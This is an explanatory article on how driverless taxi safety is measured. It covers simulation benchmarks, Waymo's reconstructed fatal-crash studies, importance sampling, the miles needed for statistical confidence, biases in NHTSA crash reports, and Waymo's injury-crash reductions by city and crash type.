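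Each Bench2Drive route contains only one hazard, and the planners were trained in the same simulated towns, yet even the best fail on more than a quarter of the routes. A newer benchmark, Fail2Drive, includes 100 rare situations alongside 100 standard ones to test whether planners can handle unfamiliar conditions (*BLUE*, 2026).

NAVSIM's scores leave less room for improvement. A planner that follows hand-written rules and is given the true positions of everything in the scene scores 89.1 (*TerraTransfer++*, 2026). Three of the networks in the table beat that using sensor data, which probably reflects how easy four seconds of recorded traffic can be more than how well the networks perceive the scene. If the car being tested cuts in sharply, the recorded driver behind doesn't brake or swerve. NAVSIM's second version adds follow-up scenes that start from places where the car might have ended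 up, and gives more weight to those nearest the planner's choice (*Adaptive-WAM*, 2026). It also doesn't penalise an offence if the human driver committed it too. Other road users still don't respond to the car.

### Simulators built from real drives

Companies can rerun their own recorded drives with new software, but the recorded road users can't react to it. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, a recorded car behind it keeps its old speed and may hit it, in a crash that a real driver would have avoided. Simulated road users can react, but they have to react as people do. If they are too careful, the car looks safer than it is. This may have happened with Apple's network, which was tested among copies of itself.

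A learned world model, such as Wayve's GAIA-1, generates the scene as well as the traffic. Waymo introduced one in February 2026, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. One of Waymo's example simulations begins with a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar images as the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes other scenes with elephants and tornadoes. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that older simulators are limited by the data companies collect on the road, while the new model can simulate situations "never directly observed by our fleet".

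Generated scenes can expose a fault that no recording would. They can't provide a crash rate on their own, because that also depends on how often cars meet each situation, and a model can generate a scene of a tornado over a freeway without any data on how often that happens.

The simulator also needs testing. One way is to rebuild a recorded scene in simulation and compare the simulated sensors' output with what the real sensors recorded. Waymo validates its sensor simulation this way, according to *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). They add that the simulation reproduces the sensors' average performance, but a real crash may well happen when the sensors do worse than average. The method also needs a recording to compare with. The scenes for which Waymo most needs a world model, such as an elephant on a freeway, are the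 hardest to check because nobody has lidar data from them.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon's team, all Waymo employees, simulated what the company's software would have done in real fatal crashes. They identified all 107 between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo runs taxis. Records were available for 92. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who wanted the results or why.

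The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They excluded crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph, which were outside the taxis' operating domain, and did not replace drivers of motorcycles, heavy vehicles or vehicles with trailers. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace. In their terms, the initiator made the first unexpected move and the responder had to react to it.

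The researchers chose the starting point of each simulation so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, Waymo's software might have avoided a crash by luck. If the original driver had been doing 20 mph over the limit, for example, the software, which obeys the limit, would have reached the junction later and might have missed the other car. The other driver never braked or swerved in the simulation, even if the real one had. The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

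| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software had a perfect score in the initiator role largely because it obeys signals and holds its lane, whereas many of the original drivers had run red lights, turned across traffic or drifted out of their lanes. The responder cases are a harder test. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four less severe ones, someone turned left across the car's path, and the software reduced the impact speed, in one case from 51 mph to 29 mph.

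The study has important gaps. The reconstructions mostly left out other traffic, which could have blocked the car's view or its escape route. Each crash had only one reconstruction, though police records often leave speeds and positions uncertain, and Scanlon's team acknowledges that some crashes were only narrowly avoided. Above all, the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it can't show how often Waymo's software would cause new ones, such as by driving into a closed lane. The scoring also covers only the first impact, so it would have missed the dragging in the Cruise crash.

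### Comparison with an attentive driver

Beating drivers who had fatal crashes is a low standard, since some of them were drunk or distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared the software with a model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger, which is a higher standard than any real person meets all the time.

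The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up, and the researchers fitted it to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. Once the model reacts, it can brake at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, and the researchers also simulated it swerving to either side.

From the 39 responder cases, the researchers excluded the three rear-end crashes and 20 cases in which Waymo's software had avoided a crash without hard braking or swerving. In the remaining 16, which needed an emergency response, Waymo's software avoided 12 crashes and the model avoided 10.

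The researchers also estimated the reduction in serious injuries as

1 − Σ *p*ᵢ(simulated) / Σ *p*ᵢ(original)

where *p*ᵢ is the highest probability of serious injury for anyone in crash *i*. The reduction was 93% for Waymo's software and 84% for the model, so the risk that remained was less than half as large with the software. The main reason was that the software reacted earlier. At 45 mph, half a second is worth 10 metres. In three of the model's six crashes, it had not begun to brake or swerve when the vehicles met.

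This is decent evidence that the software reacts quickly in an emergency, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer overall than attentive people. The model driver took over from Waymo's software at the last moment, so it started with the software's speed and position. An attentive person might have approached the junction faster or more slowly. In one case the model did worse than the original driver, who was travelling just below the speed limit, because it started at a slightly higher speed. The difference in crashes avoided is also only two, and Waymo built the car's software, the simulator and the model driver.

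### Making danger more common

Another approach is to estimate how often the software would crash in everyday traffic. A simulator that copied everyday traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful trips. Engineers can instead make dangerous events much more common, then give each crash less weight to compensate. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimated probability of a crash is

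*P̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *I*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of tests and *I*ᵢ is 1 if test *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. For the traffic situation *x*ᵢ in that test, *p* is its probability in everyday driving and *q* its probability in the simulator. The fraction *p*/*q* is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million trips. In the simulator, engineers make the cut-in happen in half of 1,000 tests. About five of the 500 cut-ins end in a crash. Each crash is given a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, which is the cut-in's frequency on real trips divided by its frequency in the tests. The estimated crash rate is 5 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. Engineers would need about five million ordinary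 trips to see five crashes.

The method works only if the simulator can produce every situation that might lead to a crash. The estimate can also be badly wrong when crashes happen in situations that engineers didn't expect to cause them. If one of the 500 tests without a cut-in ended in a crash, that crash would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate two-thousandfold. Engineers would need many more tests to find out whether it was a fluke.

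Real traffic has far too many possible situations for anyone to choose the probabilities by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move. Such a network learns nothing from most moments in traffic, so the researchers trained it only on the critical ones, discarding 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

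On a simulated two-lane highway, with tests 400 metres long, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests. After weighting, the estimate agreed with the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, about 1.6 crashes per 10 million tests. Reaching a margin of error of 30% either way took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The researchers also tested a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

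These results show that the method can reproduce the crash rate of the simulated traffic with a tiny fraction of the testing. How close this rate is to the rate on real roads depends on the traffic model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the true rate of cut-in crashes is twice the estimate. The study varied the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road, but not conditions such as weather. The car on the tracks used open-source software rather than a taxi company's.

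### Counting takeovers

For years, the most widely quoted figures on test cars were for disengagements, which occur when the automated system stops driving or the safety driver takes over. Companies testing in California report them to the state. Feng and colleagues argue that automated cars were much less safe than people, citing about one disengagement per 50,000 miles for the best system in the 2021 reports and about one crash per 530,000 miles for American drivers.

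Disengagement rates, which count how often test drivers take over, don't show which company's software is safer, because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so ten times in 100,000 miles, preventing one crash. A rival's drivers wait longer and take over twice over the same distance, preventing two crashes. The rival has the better disengagement rate but the more dangerous software. The rate also improves if a company tests on easier roads or if its driver is inattentive, as Uber's operator in Tempe was. It no longer applies once a car has no driver to take over. Feng's team notes that critics consider the measure biased, but defends its use as arguably the only public figure that covers different companies' cars.

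It is more useful to ask what would have happened without the takeover, which Waymo simulates for its test drives. Scanlon and colleagues report that in 6.1 million miles in 2019, Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations added 29 more, all with a low risk of injury. The simulated count depends on how well the simulator predicted what everyone would have done next.

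## What would prove a driverless car safer than a human driver?

Once a fleet carries the public without drivers, researchers can count its actual crashes instead of simulating what would have happened. They can then compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. A lower rate for the fleet may reflect luck, or bias if the two rates count different events or cover different kinds of driving. More miles reduce the role of luck but don't remove the bias.

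### How many miles are enough?

Statisticians usually treat crashes as random events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If a fleet has *λ* crashes per mile on average and drives *m* miles, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly *k* crashes:

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*λm*) (*λm*)ᵏ / *k*!

The same formula works for deaths, and for *k* = 0 it reduces to *e*^(−*λm*). Suppose a fleet has driven *m* miles without a death, and its owner wants to say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate *λ*. A fleet that was only as safe as people must have no more than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

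*e*^(−*λm*) = 0.05, so *λm* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

The fleet therefore has to cover the distance in which human driving would lead to three deaths on average. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, three deaths would be expected in 275 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

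The two researchers also asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive if it did have failures, as any real fleet will. The table gives their results.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
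| A rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row come from

*n* = *λ*ₐ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*ₕ − *λ*ₐ))²

where *λ*ₕ is the human rate and *λ*ₐ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely hard to prove. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

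Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo reached 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) by the end of June 2026, but it did so while carrying the public, so this evidence came after release. The 11 billion figure assumes driverless cars are modestly safer than human drivers. If they halved the death rate, an exact Poisson calculation with the same error rates puts the requirement at about 1.8 billion miles, which a large commercial fleet could cover.

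### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over those 271.3 million miles, a reduction of 94.8%. These figures imply that Waymo had about 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58.

Three is a small number, so the fleet's true average could be quite different. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the average were 8.8, the fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.6, three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 58 gives a rate between 1% and 15% of the human one, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have three or fewer with a probability of about 2 in 10²¹, so luck can't plausibly explain the whole difference.

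The huge gap between Waymo's mileage and the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year matters less than it seems to. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier count of 34 crashes in which an airbag went off, over 71.1 million miles. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the count of those 34 crashes, so the interval around the result hardly changes whether the human rate is based on 100 million miles or many billions.

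The assumption that crashes are independent is weaker, because cars that run the same software share its faults. If crashes cluster for this reason, the Poisson interval is too narrow.

The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are so rare. American police recorded about 45 injury crashes for every fatal one in 2023, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* reports 39,254 road deaths in 2024. If Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, as they did in 2022, that is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or 3.3 over Waymo's distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about 16% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would only just pass the 95% test. The national rate may also be the wrong comparison, because it includes rural highways that Waymo does not serve.

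For this reason Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, and counts them with the serious injuries. Deaths may not fall by the same 95%. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, a set of recommendations for such comparisons, advise caution about applying results from one level of severity to another, since severe crashes often have different causes from minor ones.

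### What new software does to old miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, considers how an insurer should set a price for such a fleet. Human drivers as a group change slowly, so an insurer can rely on last year's claims. Each software release, by contrast, can change the risk overnight. Jang therefore lets the crash rate depend on the city *c* and the version *v*:

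ln *λ* = *β* + *α*(*c*) + *γ*(*v*) + *δ*(*c*, *v*)

Here *β* is a common starting level, *α* and *γ* are the effects of the city and the version, and *δ* allows a version to do unusually well or badly in one city. The full model also includes road types, weather and time of day. Splitting the miles this way leaves few in each group. Over 90% of the 116 million miles in Jang's data came from three metropolitan areas, and within each area they were spread over many versions and quarters. When the model estimated a city's rate, the city's own record had a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and the rest of the estimate came from the average across cities.

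Suppose a new version has driven 10 million miles. Human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a version no better than people would still have a 12% chance of having none. The new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to pass the 95% test. Problems can be detected sooner by counting more common crashes. Waymo compares itself with a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 38 in 10 million. Its own average is 0.67 per million miles, or about 7 in 10 million.

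Waymo defends pooling by noting that recent miles make up most of its total, and that studies of automatic braking also combine different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but it is a poor way to catch a bad update. If the latest 10 million miles had four times Waymo's usual rate of injury crashes, the reduction over all 271.3 million miles would fall only from 82% to 80%.

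### The federal crash reports

Most research on driverless crashes in the United States uses the reports that companies file under the Standing General Order. NHTSA wanted these reports mainly to track defects and enforce recalls, but they have become the only national source of data on these crashes. The order originally required companies to report any crash that involved an automated driving system, or to which the system allegedly contributed, if it resulted in an injury, a death or any property damage, even a scrape to the car's underside while turning into a car park.

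A 2025 amendment brought the damage threshold for reporting a crash closer to those that states set for police reports. IIHS thinks this makes crash data for driverless cars and human drivers easier to compare. But a drop in reported crashes after mid-2025 could come from the new rule rather than from better driving. The amendment also removed the postcode from the form in June 2025, and NHTSA restored it that September.

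The public file also leaves out the day and exact location of each crash, though Waymo publishes both itself. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Without the software version, an outsider can't fit a model like Jang's from the reports alone.

The most serious gap is mileage, which no company has to report. Waymo releases its driverless miles voluntarily, but its competitors do not. In the reports for 2021 to 2024, IIHS found 10 crashes involving Zoox, another driverless taxi company, that a person would probably have reported to the police. Without its mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether that record is good or bad. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that incident reports are a form of surveillance, and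 that comparing safety also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles.

Researchers can compare the mix of crash types without knowing mileage. Jang (2026) uses this method in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* to look for types that make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The method can include every company, but it doesn't measure how often cars crash, so a fleet with an unusually mild mix of crashes could still crash too often.

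Even counting the crashes takes work. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes by removing updated versions of the same report, duplicates from different companies, crashes in parking lots and cases in which the system was not driving. Companies also record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 yields 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

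The companies also write the crash accounts. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the language model reached that conclusion in only 7. Jang had instructed it to consider only the geometry of the contact, but its answers still shifted towards the company's description.

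### What counts as a crash

Human crash figures usually come from police records, which omit most minor crashes. Comparing them with every crash reported under the Standing General Order makes driverless cars look far more dangerous than they are. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined were serious enough for a reasonable person to report, so counting all of them would overstate the crash rate by a factor of about 4.5. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

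Filtering the reports requires judgement. IIHS treated a crash as reportable if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Under Jang's written standard, 27% of the same kind of reports were reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 22%, which would raise the driverless crash rate by about a quarter. Expensive sensors also raise the rate, because a light knock that breaks a lidar can exceed a damage threshold that the same knock to an ordinary bumper would not.

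Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should, which makes them look safer than they are. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated for NHTSA that police records miss 59.7% of property-damage crashes and 31.9% of injury crashes. Waymo's safety page gives the property-damage figure as 60% in one place and, apparently by mistake, 69.7% in another. Correcting for the missing crashes means dividing the human count by the share that police record, which multiplies it by 2.5 if 59.7% are missing and by 3.3 if 69.7% are.

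Waymo's figures for injury crashes use the 32% estimate, which raises the human benchmark by 47%. This correction is sensible, but it may not be accurate for a particular city because reporting rules vary. Blincoe and colleagues list the damage at which police must record a crash as $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas. Some Californian police agencies file few or no reports of crashes without injuries.

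Underreporting nearly disappears for the worst crashes. Blincoe's team estimates that police miss 34% of people with injuries rated minor on a medical scale, 6% of those with injuries rated serious, and none of those with injuries rated severe or critical. Waymo does not correct its serious-injury benchmark for underreporting, so the comparison of 3 crashes with 58 does not depend on the 32% estimate.

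Using tows to measure crash severity is a less obvious source of error. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a severe crash, since people normally drive home if their car still runs. A driverless car that cannot resume driving itself needs recovery even when the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The automated car was more often stationary when the other vehicle hit it, so damage alone would not explain such a difference.

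The definition of a severe crash can completely change a result. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as severe, reversing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and sideswipes 2.2 times. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes remained and the ratio for sideswipes fell to 0.34. Airbag deployment is a better measure because it depends on the impact, not on a company's policy for recovering its vehicles.

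### Crashes and crashed vehicles

A subtler error is to confuse the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in them. Waymo gives the example of two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles.

Now suppose a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. Its company records one crash and 100 miles, because it does not know the other car's mileage. Comparing that rate with 0.5 makes the driverless car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although all three cars did equally well. The right human figure is the crashed-vehicle rate, which counts both human-driven cars.

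In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a driverless car's crash rate with the first figure instead of the second would make the car look nearly 80% worse than it is. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries tend to list crashes, not crashed vehicles.

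Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was properly parked. Police data exclude the same kinds of crashes for human-driven cars, so the exclusion is fair. But neither count includes crashes that a car provoked without being hit, for example by stopping so abruptly that two cars behind it collided.

### Streets, hours and weather

Crash rates vary a great deal within a city, and human drivers have more crashes per mile on ordinary streets than on freeways. A human benchmark that includes freeway miles is therefore too low for a taxi that stays on city streets, and makes the taxi look worse by comparison. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways. A company that included its own freeway miles but used a benchmark for streets would look safer than it should.

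Neighbourhoods matter too. Taxis go where people pay to be picked up, and those are often busy commercial areas. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the correction that Waymo uses. They divide a county into squares of about 1.27 square kilometres, work out the human crashed-vehicle rate *h*ₛ in each square *s*, and average the rates according to where the taxis drove:

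*B* = Σₛ *m*ₛ *h*ₛ / Σₛ *m*ₛ

where *m*ₛ is the number of driverless miles in the square. The result *B* is the crash rate that human drivers would have had if they had spread their driving over the county as Waymo did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers in a county crash 4 times per million miles downtown and once per million miles in the suburbs, and that they do 20% of their driving downtown. The county's rate is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6 crashes per million miles. If the taxis do 60% of their driving downtown, they should be compared with a human rate of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.8. Taxis that crash twice per million miles would look worse than human drivers by the county's rate but better by the adjusted rate.

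Real differences are smaller. The correction raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles County, the effect ranged from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase. The correction therefore usually makes Waymo's record look better, and its authors all worked for Waymo. The reasoning is sound, though, and Waymo publishes the data for each square so others can repeat the calculation. The correction also has practical weaknesses. The public traffic data have no counts for small local roads, the police do not always record a crash's position accurately, and one square can contain both a dangerous main road and a quiet side street.

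Time of day is harder to correct for because most traffic counts are annual averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human drivers crash more at night, especially at weekends. An average benchmark therefore understates the danger for a taxi fleet that is busy on Saturday nights and overstates it for one that works mainly in the daytime. Using 2016 estimates of San Francisco traffic by time of day, Chen and colleagues found that matching Waymo's hours changed the benchmark by between −2% and +16%. They lacked the data to correct for place and time together, and multiplying the two corrections could count the same risk twice, since the busiest streets at night may also be the most dangerous.

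Waymo argues that comparing its taxis with human drivers in the same cities largely controls for weather, because neither group drives in much snow. That is true as long as the taxis run in all the weather that people drive in. If a fleet stops for a storm or thick fog, the human benchmark includes crashes from those hours and the fleet's record does not, which makes the fleet look safer than it should by an unknown amount.

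### New cars and empty ones

Waymo's cars are newer than most cars on the road, and newer cars have better brakes, warning systems and protection for the people inside. Some of the difference in crashes and injuries could therefore come from the vehicle rather than the driving software.

Insurance claims give an idea of how much difference a newer car makes. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. The drivers of these newer cars therefore had about 20% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. For property damage claims, the taxis' reductions were 88% and 86%, which implies that drivers of the newer cars had about 14% fewer. The cars may not account for all of this difference, since people who buy new ones may also drive more carefully.

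Driverless cars can also be empty, on the way to a passenger or a depot, while a human-driven car always carries at least one person who could get hurt. Jang compared 167 driverless crashes with a national sample of crashes of human-driven cars.

| Crashes | Share with an injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless, nobody in the car | 13.8% |
| Driverless, with passengers | 43.8% |
| All driverless | 28.1% |
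| Human-driven | 65.6% |

The automated car was empty in just over half of the driverless crashes. Without those, the gap between driverless and human crashes falls from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty cars account for about 42% of it. This percentage is approximate because trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route, speed and time of day, and there were only 80 of these crashes.

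An empty car that crashes injures fewer people, which is a real benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving or of how safe passengers are during the rides they pay for. Waymo's best answer to this objection is its airbag figures. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as crashes with an injury. If empty seats explained most of the reduction in injuries, the airbag figure should be much smaller.

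### Which human driver?

Waymo's benchmark is the average of everyone who drives in the area, including drunk, tired and distracted people. It shows how the taxis compare with a city's current traffic, but not whether they drive better than a careful person, which many passengers would want to know.

A benchmark for careful drivers needs a count of the miles people drive while sober and looking at the road, which nobody records. There is therefore no crash rate from real roads to compare with Waymo's simulated model of an attentive driver.

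National figures allow a rough comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Blincoe's team attributes 33% of American road deaths in 2019 and about 8% of nonfatal injuries to crashes that alcohol caused. Crashes with a distracted driver accounted for another 29% of injuries, though some of them would have happened anyway. Subtracting all of both groups would lower the human benchmark for injuries by 37%, and Waymo's 82% reduction would become about 72%. This probably understates Waymo's advantage, because drunk drivers can still hit both sober drivers and Waymo's taxis. The choice of comparator matters much more for deaths, since alcohol alone accounts for a third of them.

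Professional drivers are another possible standard. Waymo describes its service as comparable to ordinary ride-hailing, so it often replaces an Uber or Lyft driver. The company says no public source gives these drivers' mileage and their crashes at every level of severity. Narrower comparisons exist, including one by Chen and Shladover in 2024 that compared driverless taxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

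Which human drivers to compare against depends on the decision. A passenger who would otherwise take an Uber should compare driverless taxis with Uber drivers in the cars they use. A city official who wants to know whether the taxis have made the streets safer should compare them with the drivers whose trips they replaced, and the local average is a fair substitute until there is better data. The sober, attentive driver is the best standard for judging the software's skill. Someone deciding between buying a modern car and giving up driving for taxis should compare the taxis with people driving new cars.

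### A checklist, and a stress test

In January 2024, researchers from companies, insurers and universities met in Washington to agree on how to make these comparisons. The result was the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. Scanlon and colleagues group its fifteen recommendations under three headings.

| Heading | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | Make the crash and mileage data compatible. Aim for accuracy, and where bias remains, err against the driverless car. Prefer outcomes that can be measured directly. Transform the data where that overcomes a limitation. Quantify uncertainty. |
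| Transparency | Cite every data source. Describe what both sets of data contain. Describe the fleet and where it operates. Document each step. State the limitations. |
| Interpretation | Build on earlier research and justify the scope. Ask a specific question. Keep the conclusions within what the design supports. Be careful about applying findings on minor crashes to severe ones. Give crashes per mile, not miles per crash. |

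The last recommendation matters because the same gap in miles per crash can mean very different reductions in crashes. If a fleet goes 1 million miles between crashes and human drivers go 750,000, the fleet has 25% fewer crashes per mile. If the fleet goes 500,000 miles and human drivers go 250,000, the gap is still 250,000 miles, but the fleet has 50% fewer crashes per mile.

Waymo and Cruise employees helped write the checklist, along with IIHS and several universities. Following it is voluntary, though Waymo says that it does and that work is under way to make it an international standard. A study can meet all fifteen recommendations and still rest on a poor estimate, so it helps to check how much the result depends on each estimate.

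The table does this for Waymo's injury crashes. It starts with the published comparison. Each later row resolves one more doubt against Waymo, using the sizes given above, and keeps the assumptions of the earlier rows.

| Assumption | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published comparison | 0.18 | 82% |
| Police recorded every human injury crash | 0.26 | 74% |
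| Crashes of empty taxis would have injured people as often as those with passengers | 0.41 | 59% |
| The human drivers had new cars, with 20% fewer injury crashes | 0.51 | 49% |
| The neighbourhood correction was wrong everywhere, by the largest amount found (47%) | 0.75 | 25% |

The final figure is far too pessimistic as an estimate, because police certainly miss some injuries and the neighbourhood correction is mostly justified. The adjustments also come from different samples and may overlap. But even when all of them are unfavourable to Waymo, its rate stays below the average human rate. It would be about 20% above the human rate only if the benchmark also excluded every crash that involved alcohol or distraction.

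## What does the crash record of driverless taxis show?

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record, and it publishes the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. All of its 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026 come from five areas, and human drivers crash much more often in some of these areas than in others.

### Waymo's results by city

The table gives the figures Waymo reports for each area. The last three columns show how many fewer crashes its taxis had than the human benchmark.

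| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Any injury | Airbag in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% | 90% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% | 100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% | 100% |
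| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% | 100% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's injury rate is fairly steady from city to city, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The gap between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore comes mostly from human drivers' crash rates and how Waymo estimates them.

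The rates imply one serious-injury crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. The 100% reduction in Atlanta could be due to chance. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have none about 15% of the time.

Crashes in which an airbag went off in the Waymo fell by 95%, while crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle fell by 82%. The rates imply about 13 crashes of the first kind and 80 of the second, so in most of the 80, only the other vehicle's airbags went off. This is probably because the other vehicle usually ran into the Waymo, and front airbags protect people in the striking car.

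### Which crashes remain

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
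| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed was also small, at 41%.

A simple calculation suggests why. Most rear-end crashes involve one car running into another, so human drivers are hit from behind about as often as they hit the car ahead. In about 85 of the 169 expected crashes, the human-driven car would therefore be the one hit from behind. If Waymo's taxis almost never run into the car ahead, nearly all of their 88 crashes are also hits from behind, and other drivers run into them about as often as they run into human-driven cars.

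Software can do little to stop another driver from hitting a taxi from behind while it waits at a red light. But a taxi that brakes abruptly or stops in odd places would also be hit from behind more often, and Waymo's table doesn't separate the two cases.

### Earlier studies and insurance claims

Waymo's method comes from three peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. One sets out crash rates for human drivers, and the other two compare the taxis with human benchmarks. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. The researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. They had too few miles to judge serious injuries, since at today's benchmark human drivers would have had only one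 or two serious crashes over that distance.

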